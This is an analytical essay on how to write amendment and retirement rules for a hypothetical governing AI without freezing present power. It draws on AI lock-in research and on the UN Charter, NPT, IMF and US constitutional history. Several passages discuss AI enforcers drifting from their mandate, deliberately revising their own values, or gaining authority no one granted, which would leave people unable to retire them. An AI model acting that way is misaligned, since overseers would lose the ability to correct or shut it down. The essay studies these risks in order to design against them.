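# Designing amendment and retirement procedures for a governing AI without locking in the current distribution of power

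## What a governing AI is and why the rule for changing it matters

A governing AI is an AI system with standing authority to make or enforce public decisions, for one state or for many. No such system exists, so people who write about the subject draw on constitutions, treaties, and what AI research suggests will become possible. Their work is mostly argument about a design problem, with little direct observation to settle it.

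### Terms and an example

A governing AI's mandate is the document that states what the AI may do, what it must do, and how the mandate itself can be changed. Amendment means changing the mandate by that procedure. Retirement ends the AI's authority, with or without a successor.

Suppose sixty states ban a class of engineered pathogens and, because none of them trusts the others' inspectors, have an AI enforce the ban. The mandate would list the banned organisms, let the AI read the order books of companies that sell synthetic DNA and send inspection robots into laboratories, and set penalties ranging from a warning to closing the laboratory. It would also need to specify whose agreement is enough to change the mandate or retire the AI. Within ten years biologists will probably make something dangerous that the list does not cover, or find a medical use for something on it. Some members may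 come to think that the AI closes too many laboratories, and a few may want it gone.

The founders would have good reason to entrench the ban (make it harder to change than ordinary rules), since a ban that one nervous government can loosen does little to protect the others. But entrenchment protects privilege just as well. If the five members with the largest biotechnology industries give themselves a veto over any amendment, similar to the one the permanent members of the UN Security Council hold over amendments to the UN Charter, that veto will last as long as the ban.

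Lock-in means that some feature of the world has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) define it more exactly, saying that a feature locks in at a given moment if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before that moment and far fewer outcomes keep any real probability afterwards. The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation becoming almost impossible to change, but they prefer their own definition because what is possible depends on who is trying. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) adds in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that in the central cases, the people in power could change course but never will. For a drafter, this means that a mandate can be locked in even if its amendment clause is usable on paper, because the only members with enough votes to use the clause are the ones who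 like things as they are.

### How an AI could keep a constitution in force

Both works assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. MacAskill describes four steps by which a dominant power or coalition could use AGI to enforce a constitution. First, it trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal. Second, it gives the AGI the means to do so, either by letting it run the country or by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution and refer unclear cases to the AGI. Third, it stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained neural network, in several places. Fourth, it occasionally reloads the original AGI to check whether later systems, which have kept learning, still have the original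 goal. MacAskill compares this step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

Unlike a stored text, a stored AI can answer questions. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a technology they never imagined, because they did not write enough down. An AGI could discuss borderline cases with the founders at length, then apply what it learned to new ones. The sixty states could quiz it on thousands of hypothetical organisms before they signed.

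Copying protects against physical decay. If a stored bit has a 1% chance of flipping in some period, keeping three copies on separate machines and taking a majority vote cuts the chance of a wrong reading to about 3 in 10,000. Five copies cut it to about 1 in 100,000. Because the error shrinks exponentially as copies increase, the protected form of a computation of *w* steps needs only a number of steps proportional to *w* log *w*, which is feasible even for enormous *w*. These figures assume that errors are independent. An earthquake under a data centre breaks that assumption, so copies need to be kept far apart and replaced if they go missing.

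None of this protects against learning. An AI that enforces a ban for decades has to absorb new facts and new habits of judgement, and if its goals are tangled up with the rest of its thinking, as human goals seem to be, some of that learning may shift them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose several defences:

- The institution frequently resets working systems to a state that it has already tested.
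- For a hard decision it starts many fresh copies of the original, briefs each one differently, and compares their conclusions.
- Less-informed copies question the better-informed ones and look for any summary of the new reasoning that the original would have rejected.

If an argument still causes trouble after all that, a cautious institution can refuse to let its systems think about it. The paper accepts that a constitution that would fail under philosophical scrutiny could then survive because its enforcer had stopped philosophical inquiry.

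The remaining ingredient is independence from human help. Many governments have fallen because soldiers or officials launched a coup, or stood by while others did. If AI systems that share the institution's goal do those jobs, nobody is left to carry out that kind of coup. A popular revolt is still conceivable, but the three authors think loyal forces would defeat it if their advantage in power were large enough. Surveillance would not be expensive either. In 2022, renting eight processors cost about $10 an hour, and one estimate puts their combined computing power at or above that of a human brain. The three authors doubt that an institution would need to watch everybody, and suggest it might be enough to control access to very destructive weapons and prevent unauthorised departures into space.

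This part of their case assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. MacAskill relaxes that assumption: two countries could bind themselves by an AI-enforced treaty if each could verify that all of the other's military and police AIs were built to respect it. Verifying this would take much better tools for reading a neural network's weights than anyone had when MacAskill wrote. The pathogen ban is closer to the treaty case.

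Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue about whether lock-in is feasible and say little about how likely it is. They call their arguments on preserving information and fending off disruption solid. They are somewhat less certain about aligning AI and preventing drift, since they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because it is compatible with complete stagnation. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. MacAskill is not confident that the relevant events will happen, but he expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his paper, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving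 AI) starting within ten years at over one in three. These are considered guesses, not measurements, by people who have thought about the question for longer than almost anyone.

An institution could be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest democratic voting and moral reflection as candidates, and point out that an institution able to prevent every revolution could still let its population change the system by voting. A well-made mandate would likewise be very hard to break but open to change by one known route.

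### Why the written procedure would carry more weight

Human constitutions can change in practice without being amended. Courts can reinterpret the text. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection permitted racially segregated railway carriages, and in 1954 it held that the same guarantee, with its wording unchanged, forbade segregated schools. Officials can also leave clauses unenforced. Section 2 of that amendment reduces the representation in Congress of states that deny eligible men the vote, but Congress never applied it during the decades when southern states kept Black citizens from voting.

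Regimes also change in less orderly ways. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "thousand-year Reich" after twelve years. Rulers also die, and their successors want different things. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing, so death may limit dictators' rule less than it seems to. New technology can also bring change, as the printing press did by helping Protestantism spread.

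A faithful AI enforcer would narrow nearly all of these informal routes to change. It could test a new reading of the mandate against the original system's understanding. It would apply a neglected clause in its ninetieth year as it did in its first, and it would neither die nor depend on an army that might change sides. Later generations can often work around a bad amendment clause under human government, but with a faithful enforcer, most of their power to change anything would depend on that clause. If it contained a mistake, such as a threshold that no proposal can reach, they would have no informal way to fix it. An overly loose clause is also dangerous, because a temporary majority could use it to rewrite the rules in its own favour, and the AI would enforce the new version just as faithfully.

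Temporary power can become permanent by the same means. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can secure their position for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those years to secure forty. He calls the point at which this becomes self-sustaining "lock-in escape velocity". The process may start when AGI is first built. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from Forethought, the research group that also published MacAskill's paper, points out that whoever first builds AGI must choose which constitution to align it to, and that the obvious course is to give the project's own governing board the final say on changing it. The paper therefore favours an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. It also recommends fixed, weighted votes for the countries in the project, because a one-person-one-vote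 rule would reward whichever country multiplied its population fastest once digital citizens became possible. It acknowledges that weights fixed at the founding could become very disproportionate later. Fixing them to prevent a future grab for power would therefore preserve the present ranking of states.

An AI might not be faithful enough to its original rules to make them permanent. Alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, remains unsolved, and Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, concludes that none of the available fixes can yet be counted on to work. But if the AI drifts from those rules, people do not regain the routes to change that they lost. When a court rereads a clause, judges who live under the constitution choose the new meaning and have to defend it, whereas an AI's idea of a "pathogen" can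 shift over years of learning without anyone choosing the change or perhaps even noticing it. The prospect of drift therefore weakens the prediction of permanence but strengthens the case for a retirement procedure that works without the AI's cooperation. That need is more acute if the AI deliberately revises its own values.

Several AIs might also compete. A reader of Forethought's summary asked whether institutions with conflicting values would fight until something like natural selection took over, in which case any founding text would have little effect. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly sets this question aside by assuming one dominant institution. MacAskill's partial answer is that defence may become so much easier than attack that rivals keep what they hold indefinitely, which would freeze the division of power without a single enforcer. Whether technology will favour defence is unknown. If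 it does not, the pathogen ban could end because one member's AI defeated the others', which the other members would be unlikely to accept as a way of changing the rules.

A third qualification seems to me the most important in practice.

An early governing AI would still need people to run power stations, repair data centres and carry out some of its orders, and those people could refuse. Such informal routes to change would close gradually as automation spreads. Founders could deliberately keep one open, for instance by requiring the AI to follow a human court's interpretation of its mandate, but they would have to write that requirement into the text and specify who appoints the judges.

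### The 2026 dispute over handing authority to AI

Whether anyone should build such a system became a public dispute in November 2026. The favourable view is called handoverism, which Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines as the belief that humanity should hand control of its future to an all-powerful AI. Milder versions exist. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five: Kemalist AI, President Claude (named after the AI company Anthropic's model), Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Under Kemalist AI, military AIs are loyal to democracy itself rather than to any officeholder. President Claude lets an AI stand for president. Parliament of Angels gives every citizen an AI delegate, trained on that citizen's opinions, to negotiate and vote with all the others.

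Supporters of a governing AI start from the view that the state provides services such as public order and redistribution. If machines provide them better, supporters see no more reason to insist on human legislators than on human rubbish collectors. Their stronger argument is that a governing AI could prevent coups. Would-be tyrants fail today because they need workers and soldiers, who may refuse. Once AI does both jobs, whoever commands the military AIs can rule without anyone's consent, and dividing the command among several officials only means that several have to conspire. Machines loyal to the constitution would remove the opportunity for a coup. They would also be the mechanism that MacAskill describes, so its implications for the amendment clause apply here too.

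Teslo (2026) counters in *Handing over humanity* that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. Teslo had recently moved to San Francisco and found that many people there consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes available. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, but this is one observer's impression. Other critics accept that people may sensibly delegate particular decisions, but object to a few technologists making a permanent choice for everyone. The most pessimistic critics reject handover but consider every known alternative unstable or worse, except not building superintelligent AI.

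The heads of the leading companies rejected the idea of handing society over to AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. Three days later Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, favoured letting AI make the decisions on which lives and safety depend, though he had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

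Amodei called the charge absurd. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Earlier that month, Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Williams does not believe Amodei's disavowal, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed the earlier remarks. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build.

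Amodei's distinction is reasonable, but it quickly blurs in the case of the pathogen ban. Searching order books for suspicious DNA is a task, but as soon as the members want the ban to work, the AI also has to govern, by closing a laboratory even when the laboratory's own government objects.

AI systems may also gain authority without anyone deciding to give it to them. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, writes in a personal capacity about companies whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people can. In his scenario, human managers only slow these companies down, so competition pushes the managers to step back, and people lose their primacy across the whole economy. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball, speaking at Harvard in October,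 said the industry shares this expectation because people think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good, and urged the audience to reject it. Authority gained this way would have no mandate, and so no agreed procedure for amending it or taking it back.

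## How founding documents freeze the power of their day

Founders who do agree on an amendment procedure write it while a few of them hold most of the power, and the document is of little use unless those few sign. Such negotiations have produced five devices. The founders can name the members whose consent every amendment needs, or use a date to identify the same members. They can set the approval threshold just high enough that one member can block an amendment alone. They can put a particular privilege beyond amendment, or they can require unanimity. Each device is in force somewhere today, in documents old enough to show what happened when power shifted.

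### Vetoes for named states

The published text of Article 23 of the UN Charter gives permanent seats on the Security Council to five states by name: the Republic of China, France, the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Article 27, any of the five can veto any Council decision that isn't procedural. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force, so a permanent member can veto action against itself.

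The UN Charter's chapter on amendments extends the veto to changes to the Charter itself. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Any one of those five could therefore block an amendment abolishing the veto, even if the UN's other 192 members supported it.

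Smaller states objected to this in 1945 and got Article 109(3) as a concession. If no conference to review the Charter had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, a proposal to call one would automatically go on that session's agenda. A simple majority of the Assembly and any seven members of the Council could then convene it, so no permanent member could prevent the meeting. But its recommendations would still need ratification by all five permanent members. In 1955 the Assembly decided that a conference should take place "at an appropriate time" and appointed a committee to recommend when. The committee never settled on a time, and the conference has never met. The clause ensured that the Assembly discussed a conference in 1955, but states had little reason to hold one when any permanent member could block its recommendations.

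By 1963 UN membership had more than doubled, mostly through decolonisation, and in December of that year the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from eleven members to fifteen. The change took effect on 31 August 1965, according to the United Nations. Of the permanent members, only the Republic of China voted for it. France and the Soviet Union voted against and the other two abstained, yet all five ratified it within two years. They could accept the change because all four new seats went to elected members with two-year terms. The five lost some influence, since they now needed four elected members on their side instead of two, but they kept their vetoes.

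The most recent Charter amendment took effect in 1973 and enlarged a different body, the Economic and Social Council. No amendment has given India a permanent seat, though it has about twenty times the population of Britain or France. Brookings' *The governance of the International Monetary Fund at age 75* questions how such an arrangement can still be legitimate.

Article 23 still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union as permanent members, although the People's Republic of China and Russia now hold those seats. After the communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, the defeated government on Taiwan kept China's seat for another 22 years and vetoed Mongolia's admission to the UN in 1955. In 1971 the Assembly recognised the People's Republic as China's only legitimate representative (Congressional Research Service, *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions*, 2026).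 Because the Assembly treated this as a question of who spoke for an existing member, no permanent member could veto it. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, President Yeltsin wrote to the Secretary-General that Russia would continue its membership, and no member objected.

People can read "Union of Soviet Socialist Republics" as "Russia" when it suits everyone. A governing AI that took its founders' wording literally might treat the Soviet seat as vacant, or conclude that amendment had become impossible because the Soviet Union could no longer give one of the five required ratifications. A mandate that names states would therefore also need rules for what happens when a named state splits, merges or has two rival governments.

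### A date in place of names

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX(3) as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months later. It doesn't list the states that qualify, but everyone at the signing knew that they were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, and that no other state could ever meet the definition.

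The definition exempts the five from the promise that all other parties make, never to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons. It also gives each of them a veto over amendments, because Article VIII requires approval by a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state that has joined. The same article gives a veto to every party that sits on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on the day the amendment is sent to the parties. Part of the 35-seat board changes each year, so the group of states holding these vetoes changes too, while the five keep theirs permanently. The same majority, including every state with a veto, must then ratify the amendment, and even then it binds only the parties that ratify it.

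France and China benefited from the definition long before they accepted the treaty. France abstained when the General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, according to the IAEA, and the People's Republic of China did not yet have a UN seat. Both joined in 1992 as nuclear-weapon states, as the date in the definition allowed. India also abstained in 1968. It exploded its first device in 1974, Pakistan and North Korea have tested weapons since, and Israel almost certainly has them. None of these four counts as a nuclear-weapon state. India could join only by disarming, or by persuading all five and the board to change the definition. The parties have never amended the treaty, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely at a conference scheduled under its terms to decide whether it should continue.

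There is a good reason to keep the date fixed. If the parties updated it every twenty years, any state that built a bomb in time for the next update would gain a legal right to keep it. But this justifies only the exemption, since discouraging new nuclear weapons does not require giving the five old holders a veto over every future change to the text. The drafters could have used the date to define who may keep weapons and written a separate rule for amendment. The drafters of an AI mandate might be tempted to use a fixed date in the same way. "States in which a company had trained a frontier AI model before 1 January 2027" sounds like a general criterion, but in practice it would cover only a few identifiable states.

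### A threshold fitted to one member

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial crisis, allocates most of its votes by quota, the sum each member pays in. *Weighted Voting in the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank* (Gianaris, 1990) describes how the American negotiator, Harry Dexter White, wanted special majorities for many decisions so that the United States could block those it disliked. Britain's negotiator, John Maynard Keynes, preferred simple majorities. White largely got his way on amendments. The original Articles of Agreement (reproduced on GovInfo, the US government's archive) required three-fifths of the members, with four-fifths of the votes, to approve an amendment. The United States began with about 33% of the votes, far more than it needed to block one.

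By the 1970s that lead was shrinking. Oil-exporting countries were to get larger quotas, which would take the American share below 20% and end the US veto. Gianaris reports that the United States agreed to this only after the other members accepted an 85% majority for about thirty kinds of decision, including amendments. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement* gives the current requirement as 113 members with 85% of the votes, and the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025) puts the American share at 16.49%.

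| Year | US share of votes | Share needed to amend | All other members together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | about 33% | 80% | about 67% |
| 1990 | 19.1% | 85% | 80.9% |
| 2025 | 16.49% | 85% | 83.51% |

Under the old 80% threshold, the other members could have outvoted the United States by 1990. Britain started with about 16% of the votes, which was too few for a veto under that threshold. The United States has a veto today with nearly the same share because the threshold is now higher.

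The United States has used this method elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Cheapskates* noted in 1986 that a bigger share for Japan at the World Bank would probably end the veto Washington held with its 20% share. Three years later, the bank's members raised its amendment threshold to 85%. A US statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§282n Authority to Agree to Amendments to Articles of Agreement* authorises the American governor of the International Finance Corporation, the bank's private-sector arm, to accept the same increase there.

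China's share of world output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024. China is now the third-largest member of the IMF by votes, but the Congressional Research Service finds that its voting share falls further short of its economic weight than any other member's. According to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*, recalculating quotas with the IMF's 2010 formula would reportedly raise China's share by more than 7 percentage points and lower the United States' share by about 2.5, which would end the US veto. But the IMF's *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* requires 85% of the vote for any change in quotas, so the United States would have to agree to the recalculation.

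Even changes that leave the veto alone have been slow. In 1997 the IMF's governors approved an amendment to give a first allocation of the Fund's reserve asset to countries that had joined since 1981, about a fifth of the membership. The United States accepted it twelve years later. In 2010 the governors adopted a package that moved some votes to emerging economies. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015) calculated that the package would lower the American share only slightly and preserve the veto, but Congress held it up until the end of 2015. In 2019 the United States blocked a redistribution that most members supported, according to *US blocks IMF voting rights redistribution* (2019) by the Bretton Woods Project, which campaigns on the IMF and the World Bank. The next deal, in December 2023, enlarged the quotas but kept every country's share the same. Lawder and Shalal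 reported for Reuters that Congress had still not approved it by April 2026.

The IMF's text names no state, so its rule looks more neutral than the Security Council's, and its voting weights have changed. This makes it the more instructive case for a drafter. A clause that requires "85% of votes" could pass any check for named privileges and still give one member a veto, and the members can raise the threshold again whenever that veto is in danger.

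### A privilege beyond amendment

Under Article V, most parts of the US Constitution can change if two-thirds of each house of Congress proposes an amendment and three-quarters of the states ratify it. But no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent.

This clause benefited the small states, which feared that the large ones would use the amendment procedure to undo the bargain that gave every state equal votes in the Senate. Madison's notes on the Constitutional Convention record that the small states' "murmurs" prompted the clause two days before the signing, and that the delegates accepted it without debate. In the 1790 census, Virginia had about 13 times as many people as Delaware. By 2020, California had almost 70 times as many as Wyoming, yet every state still has two senators, and none has ever agreed to have fewer than the others.

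Unlike the UN's vetoes, the Senate clause protects the weaker members, and it covers states that did not exist in 1787. Wyoming joined in 1890 with the same guarantee as Delaware. But the clause guarantees each state only as many votes as the others, not a fixed share of the Senate. Congress admits new states by ordinary law, and between November 1889 and July 1890 six western states joined, adding twelve senators and shrinking each older state's share of the votes. If the members of the pathogen ban had equal votes that no amendment could remove, a bloc could still increase its power by admitting its allies.

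Lawyers still argue about whether two amendments could get around the clause. It forbids taking away a state's equal vote, but it does not expressly forbid an amendment that deletes the clause, after which a second amendment could take the vote away. The question has remained theoretical in the United States because no such pair of amendments has come close to passing. An AI enforcing a mandate with a similar gap would have to choose an interpretation, so the drafters need to say whether a protected clause can itself be repealed. Another exception in Article V, which shielded the slave trade from amendment, expired in 1808.

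### Unanimity

A unanimity requirement most benefits whoever gains from the present rules, since that member can keep them by withholding agreement. It seems the fairest of the five devices because it gives every member the same veto.

The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) is the World Bank's main lending arm. The *IBRD Articles of Agreement* contains three provisions that can change only if all members accept. Two of them, the right to withdraw and the limit on what a member owes if the bank runs up losses, protect any member against the rest. A small country might reasonably refuse to join without them.

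The third is the right of every member to buy its proportional share of any new capital. A country with 4% of the shares can buy 4% of a new issue and so stay at 4%. A growing economy can therefore increase its share only if other members choose not to buy all they are entitled to. Vestergaard and Wade argue that this lets any shareholder veto the dilution of its own voting share. They find that reforms meant to make voting power more equitable have brought only fractional adjustments, which often eroded in later years. The right benefits members whose shares are large for the present size of their economies, and any one of them can also block its abolition.

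Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, an amendment needed the approval of every state legislature. Congress could not levy taxes, and in 1781 it asked for the power to collect a 5% duty on imports to pay its war debts. Rhode Island, with under 2% of the population, refused. New York later blocked a second attempt. In 1787, delegates who had met to revise the Articles wrote a new constitution instead. It needed only nine states to ratify it and would apply only to those that did. The new government began work in 1789 with eleven states. Rhode Island ratified in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32.

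The delegates got around the Articles' unanimity rule by ignoring it. An AI enforcing the Articles would have had to treat the new government as unlawful for more than a year, and Rhode Island, knowing this, might never have ratified. A unanimity rule for retiring an AI would also let one member block the rest. If all 60 members had to agree to retire the AI that enforces the pathogen ban, and its inspections fell mainly on one country's competitors, that country could keep it running against the wishes of the other 59.

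### What the vetoes achieved

Defenders of the UN's vetoes point to its predecessor, the League of Nations, which the United States never joined because the Senate refused. In February 1933 the League's Assembly condemned Japan's occupation of Manchuria by 42 votes to 1. As a party to the dispute, Japan could not block the report, and it gave notice of withdrawal the next month. Germany gave notice in October. When smaller states attacked the veto at the San Francisco conference in 1945, Senator Tom Connally, a US delegate, told them that they could defeat it if they wished but would be tearing up the Charter. He ripped up a draft to show what he meant. The US Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2, and no permanent member has ever left the UN.

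This history gives little support to a veto over amendment. Japan left the League over a judgement against Japan, not a change to the rules. A veto like the one in Article 27 would not have prevented that judgement, because it applies only in the Security Council, where a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a settlement. It would have protected Japan against sanctions or force, but the League had used neither. A great power could fairly argue that its Council veto is worthless if two-thirds of the members can delete it, but that justifies protecting only that provision, whereas Article 108 lets each of the five block an amendment on any subject. The need to win over Britain and France in 1945 also does not justify giving them a permanent veto.

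Gianaris defends weighted votes at the IMF on different grounds, arguing that they work. The United States supplied about a third of the Fund's initial money, and in 1983 and 1984 the Fund lent roughly $22 billion to members in difficulty, while the UN, with its equal votes in the Assembly, struggled to carry out its decisions. The comparison is weak, since lending to willing borrowers is easier than stopping wars. Gianaris also points out that members rarely vote, and that the Fund held only thirty formal votes up to mid-1971. But Gianaris accepts that voting strength shapes the compromises members reach beforehand, so a veto can matter even if nobody uses it.

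Privileges that keep established powers in an institution can also lead rising powers to build another. The Congressional Research Service reports that many observers see China's dissatisfaction with its voting share as one of its motives for creating the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China holds 26.4% of the votes at that bank, and amending the charter takes three-quarters, so China can block amendments, as the United States can at the IMF.

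In the pathogen ban, the five members with the largest biotechnology industries could demand a veto as a condition of joining, as the great powers did at San Francisco, because a ban without them would achieve little. They would have the most bargaining power before they signed, while the AI had no inspectors in their laboratories.

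## How hard amendment should be: the arguments and the record of constitutions

A drafter who denies the five biotechnology powers a veto still has to decide how much agreement an amendment should need. Writers on constitutions have argued about this since the eighteenth century, and in recent decades political scientists have tried to measure the effects of strict and loose amendment rules.

### The case for entrenchment

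Defenders of entrenchment often compare a constitution to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering the ship towards them. People decide in a calm year that they will not cancel elections or close newspapers in a frightened one. The members of the pathogen ban would also face frightening moments. If a rumour spread that a hostile group had made a listed organism, several governments would want an exemption for their own "defensive" research. If a bare majority could grant it, the ban would fail when it mattered most.

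The political theorist Jon Elster, who did much to popularise the comparison with Ulysses, later decided that it fits constitutions poorly. Ulysses bound only himself, and only until his ship had passed the Sirens, whereas the founders of a constitution mostly bind their opponents and people not yet born.

A better argument for entrenchment is that it lets rivals make promises they can rely on. In Belgium, Dutch speakers outnumber French speakers and could outvote them in parliament on any subject. *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* (Tsebelis, 2025) describes how the two sides settled part of their quarrel in 1970. The French speakers got equal numbers in the cabinet, a procedure for stopping bills that would harm the linguistic minority, and a special-majority requirement for future laws on relations between the communities. The Dutch speakers got the cultural autonomy they wanted.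 The French speakers would have had little reason to agree if the majority could have revoked their protections the following year.

A promise of this kind also needs enforcement, and no outside authority makes a government obey its own constitution. *Constitutional Rigidity Matters* (Tsebelis 2022) therefore calls a constitution a self-enforcing contract. Such a contract works when citizens can recognise a violation and expect one another to resist it, which is easier if the text rarely changes. In the pathogen ban, a state that opens its laboratories to inspection needs to know that the others can't vote next year to exempt their own.

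The weakness of this defence is that entrenchment protects whichever minority is strong enough to demand it at the founding. Slaveholders got protection from amendment at the US Constitutional Convention in 1787, where the people they enslaved had no delegates.

### The case for letting the living decide

In 1790 Edmund Burke argued that the English Parliament of 1688 had bound the nation's descendants to the monarchy forever. Thomas Paine answered in *Rights of Man* that no generation owns the ones that follow. Thomas Jefferson had already applied the same idea to constitutions in a letter to James Madison. He calculated from French mortality tables that half the adults alive on any given day would be dead in about 19 years. After that, the people who had agreed to a constitution would no longer be a majority, so Jefferson thought the constitution should lapse.

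Paine held that the living consent to a law if they could repeal it and do not. Jefferson had already argued that a power of repeal is no substitute for an expiry date, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from using it. On either view, a mandate needs an amendment clause that people can actually use, and if Jefferson is right, it also needs an expiry clause.

Madison objected that a government that lapsed on schedule might leave an interval with no government at all, and that every deadline would unsettle property in the years before it. He added that the dead also leave debts they ran up for the benefit of the living, such as the cost of winning independence. And if only express consent counted, each person who came of age would have to approve every law. These objections are much stronger against Jefferson's fixed deadline than against Paine's milder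 position.

Founders also make plain mistakes. The US Constitution originally gave each presidential elector two votes, without separate votes for president and vice-president. In 1800 Jefferson tied with his running mate, and the House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to break the tie. The Twelfth Amendment fixed the rule in 1804. Other provisions go out of date. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) notes that Germany's constitution of 1871 spent 11 of its 78 articles on railways and the telegraph. A list of dangerous organisms would become outdated much faster.

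A defender of strict rules can answer that a bad enough mistake will persuade even a large majority to repair it, as happened in 1804. But that works only if nobody with the power to block the repair gains from the mistake. According to Law & Liberty's *Scalia and Ginsburg on Constitutional Amendments*, Justice Antonin Scalia once calculated that less than 2% of the American population could prevent an amendment, and he said, "It ought to be hard, but not that hard."

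### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton tested the argument on the constitutions of every independent state from 1789 to 2006. They counted 792, of which 192 were still in force. They considered a constitution to have ended when a government suspended it or replaced it without following its amendment procedure. The average life was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19 years, also Jefferson's figure. Constitutions last longer in democracies. Richard Albert, a scholar of constitutional amendment, gives their average life as 43 years in Leviton's interview *Made to Be Broken*.

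The three measured flexibility by each constitution's amendment procedure rather than by its number of amendments, because the wars and crises that cause amendments also destroy constitutions. They estimated how much each feature of a procedure, such as the number of bodies that must approve, changed the chance of an amendment in a given year. They used those estimates to score each constitution, then put the score into a model of survival alongside wars, coups, wealth, ethnic division and other risks. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching its fiftieth year, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

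The gap is very large, and Elkins and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for it. They argue that the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants to do something it forbids. Such a leader will amend the constitution if that is easy, but may replace it if amendment is hard. Between 1994 and 2004, presidents in Argentina, Brazil and Colombia got constitutional amendments that allowed them to run again. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela could not get amendments past their legislatures, so they replaced the constitutions.

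These cases also show why survival is a poor measure of success. Brazil's constitution outlasted Venezuela's partly because the president could get it changed more easily. Amendment can also amount to replacement. South Korea has completely rewritten its constitution several times by amendment, though that seems to be unusual. Across 92 features of the texts, amended constitutions correlated at 0.98 with their earlier versions, while replacements correlated at only 0.53 with their predecessors.

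Norway is the favourite example of a flexible constitution. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that a bicentenary paper by Ginsburg and Melton credited the survival of the 1814 constitution mainly to how easily Norwegians can change it. The article adds that only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have reached the age of 100. But International IDEA's *Norway's Enduring Constitution* (2014) ranks Norway's second in longevity, behind that of the United States, which is one of the hardest in the world to amend. Albert's *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* counts fifteen amendments in the first third of the US constitution's history, seven in the second and five in the last. American courts have done much of the adapting instead, and Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer where a court can review whether laws comply with them.

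### Whether the amendment rule matters

Researchers have struggled to show that stricter rules produce fewer amendments. Lutz (1994), in *Toward a Theory of Constitutional Amendment*, made the first systematic attempt, using every amendment in the 50 American states since 1776. He estimated how much each procedural step added to the difficulty of amendment, summed the estimates into an index, and checked the index against 32 national constitutions. Constitutions with harder procedures tended to have fewer amendments, and longer constitutions tended to have more, presumably because a detailed text gives people more to change.

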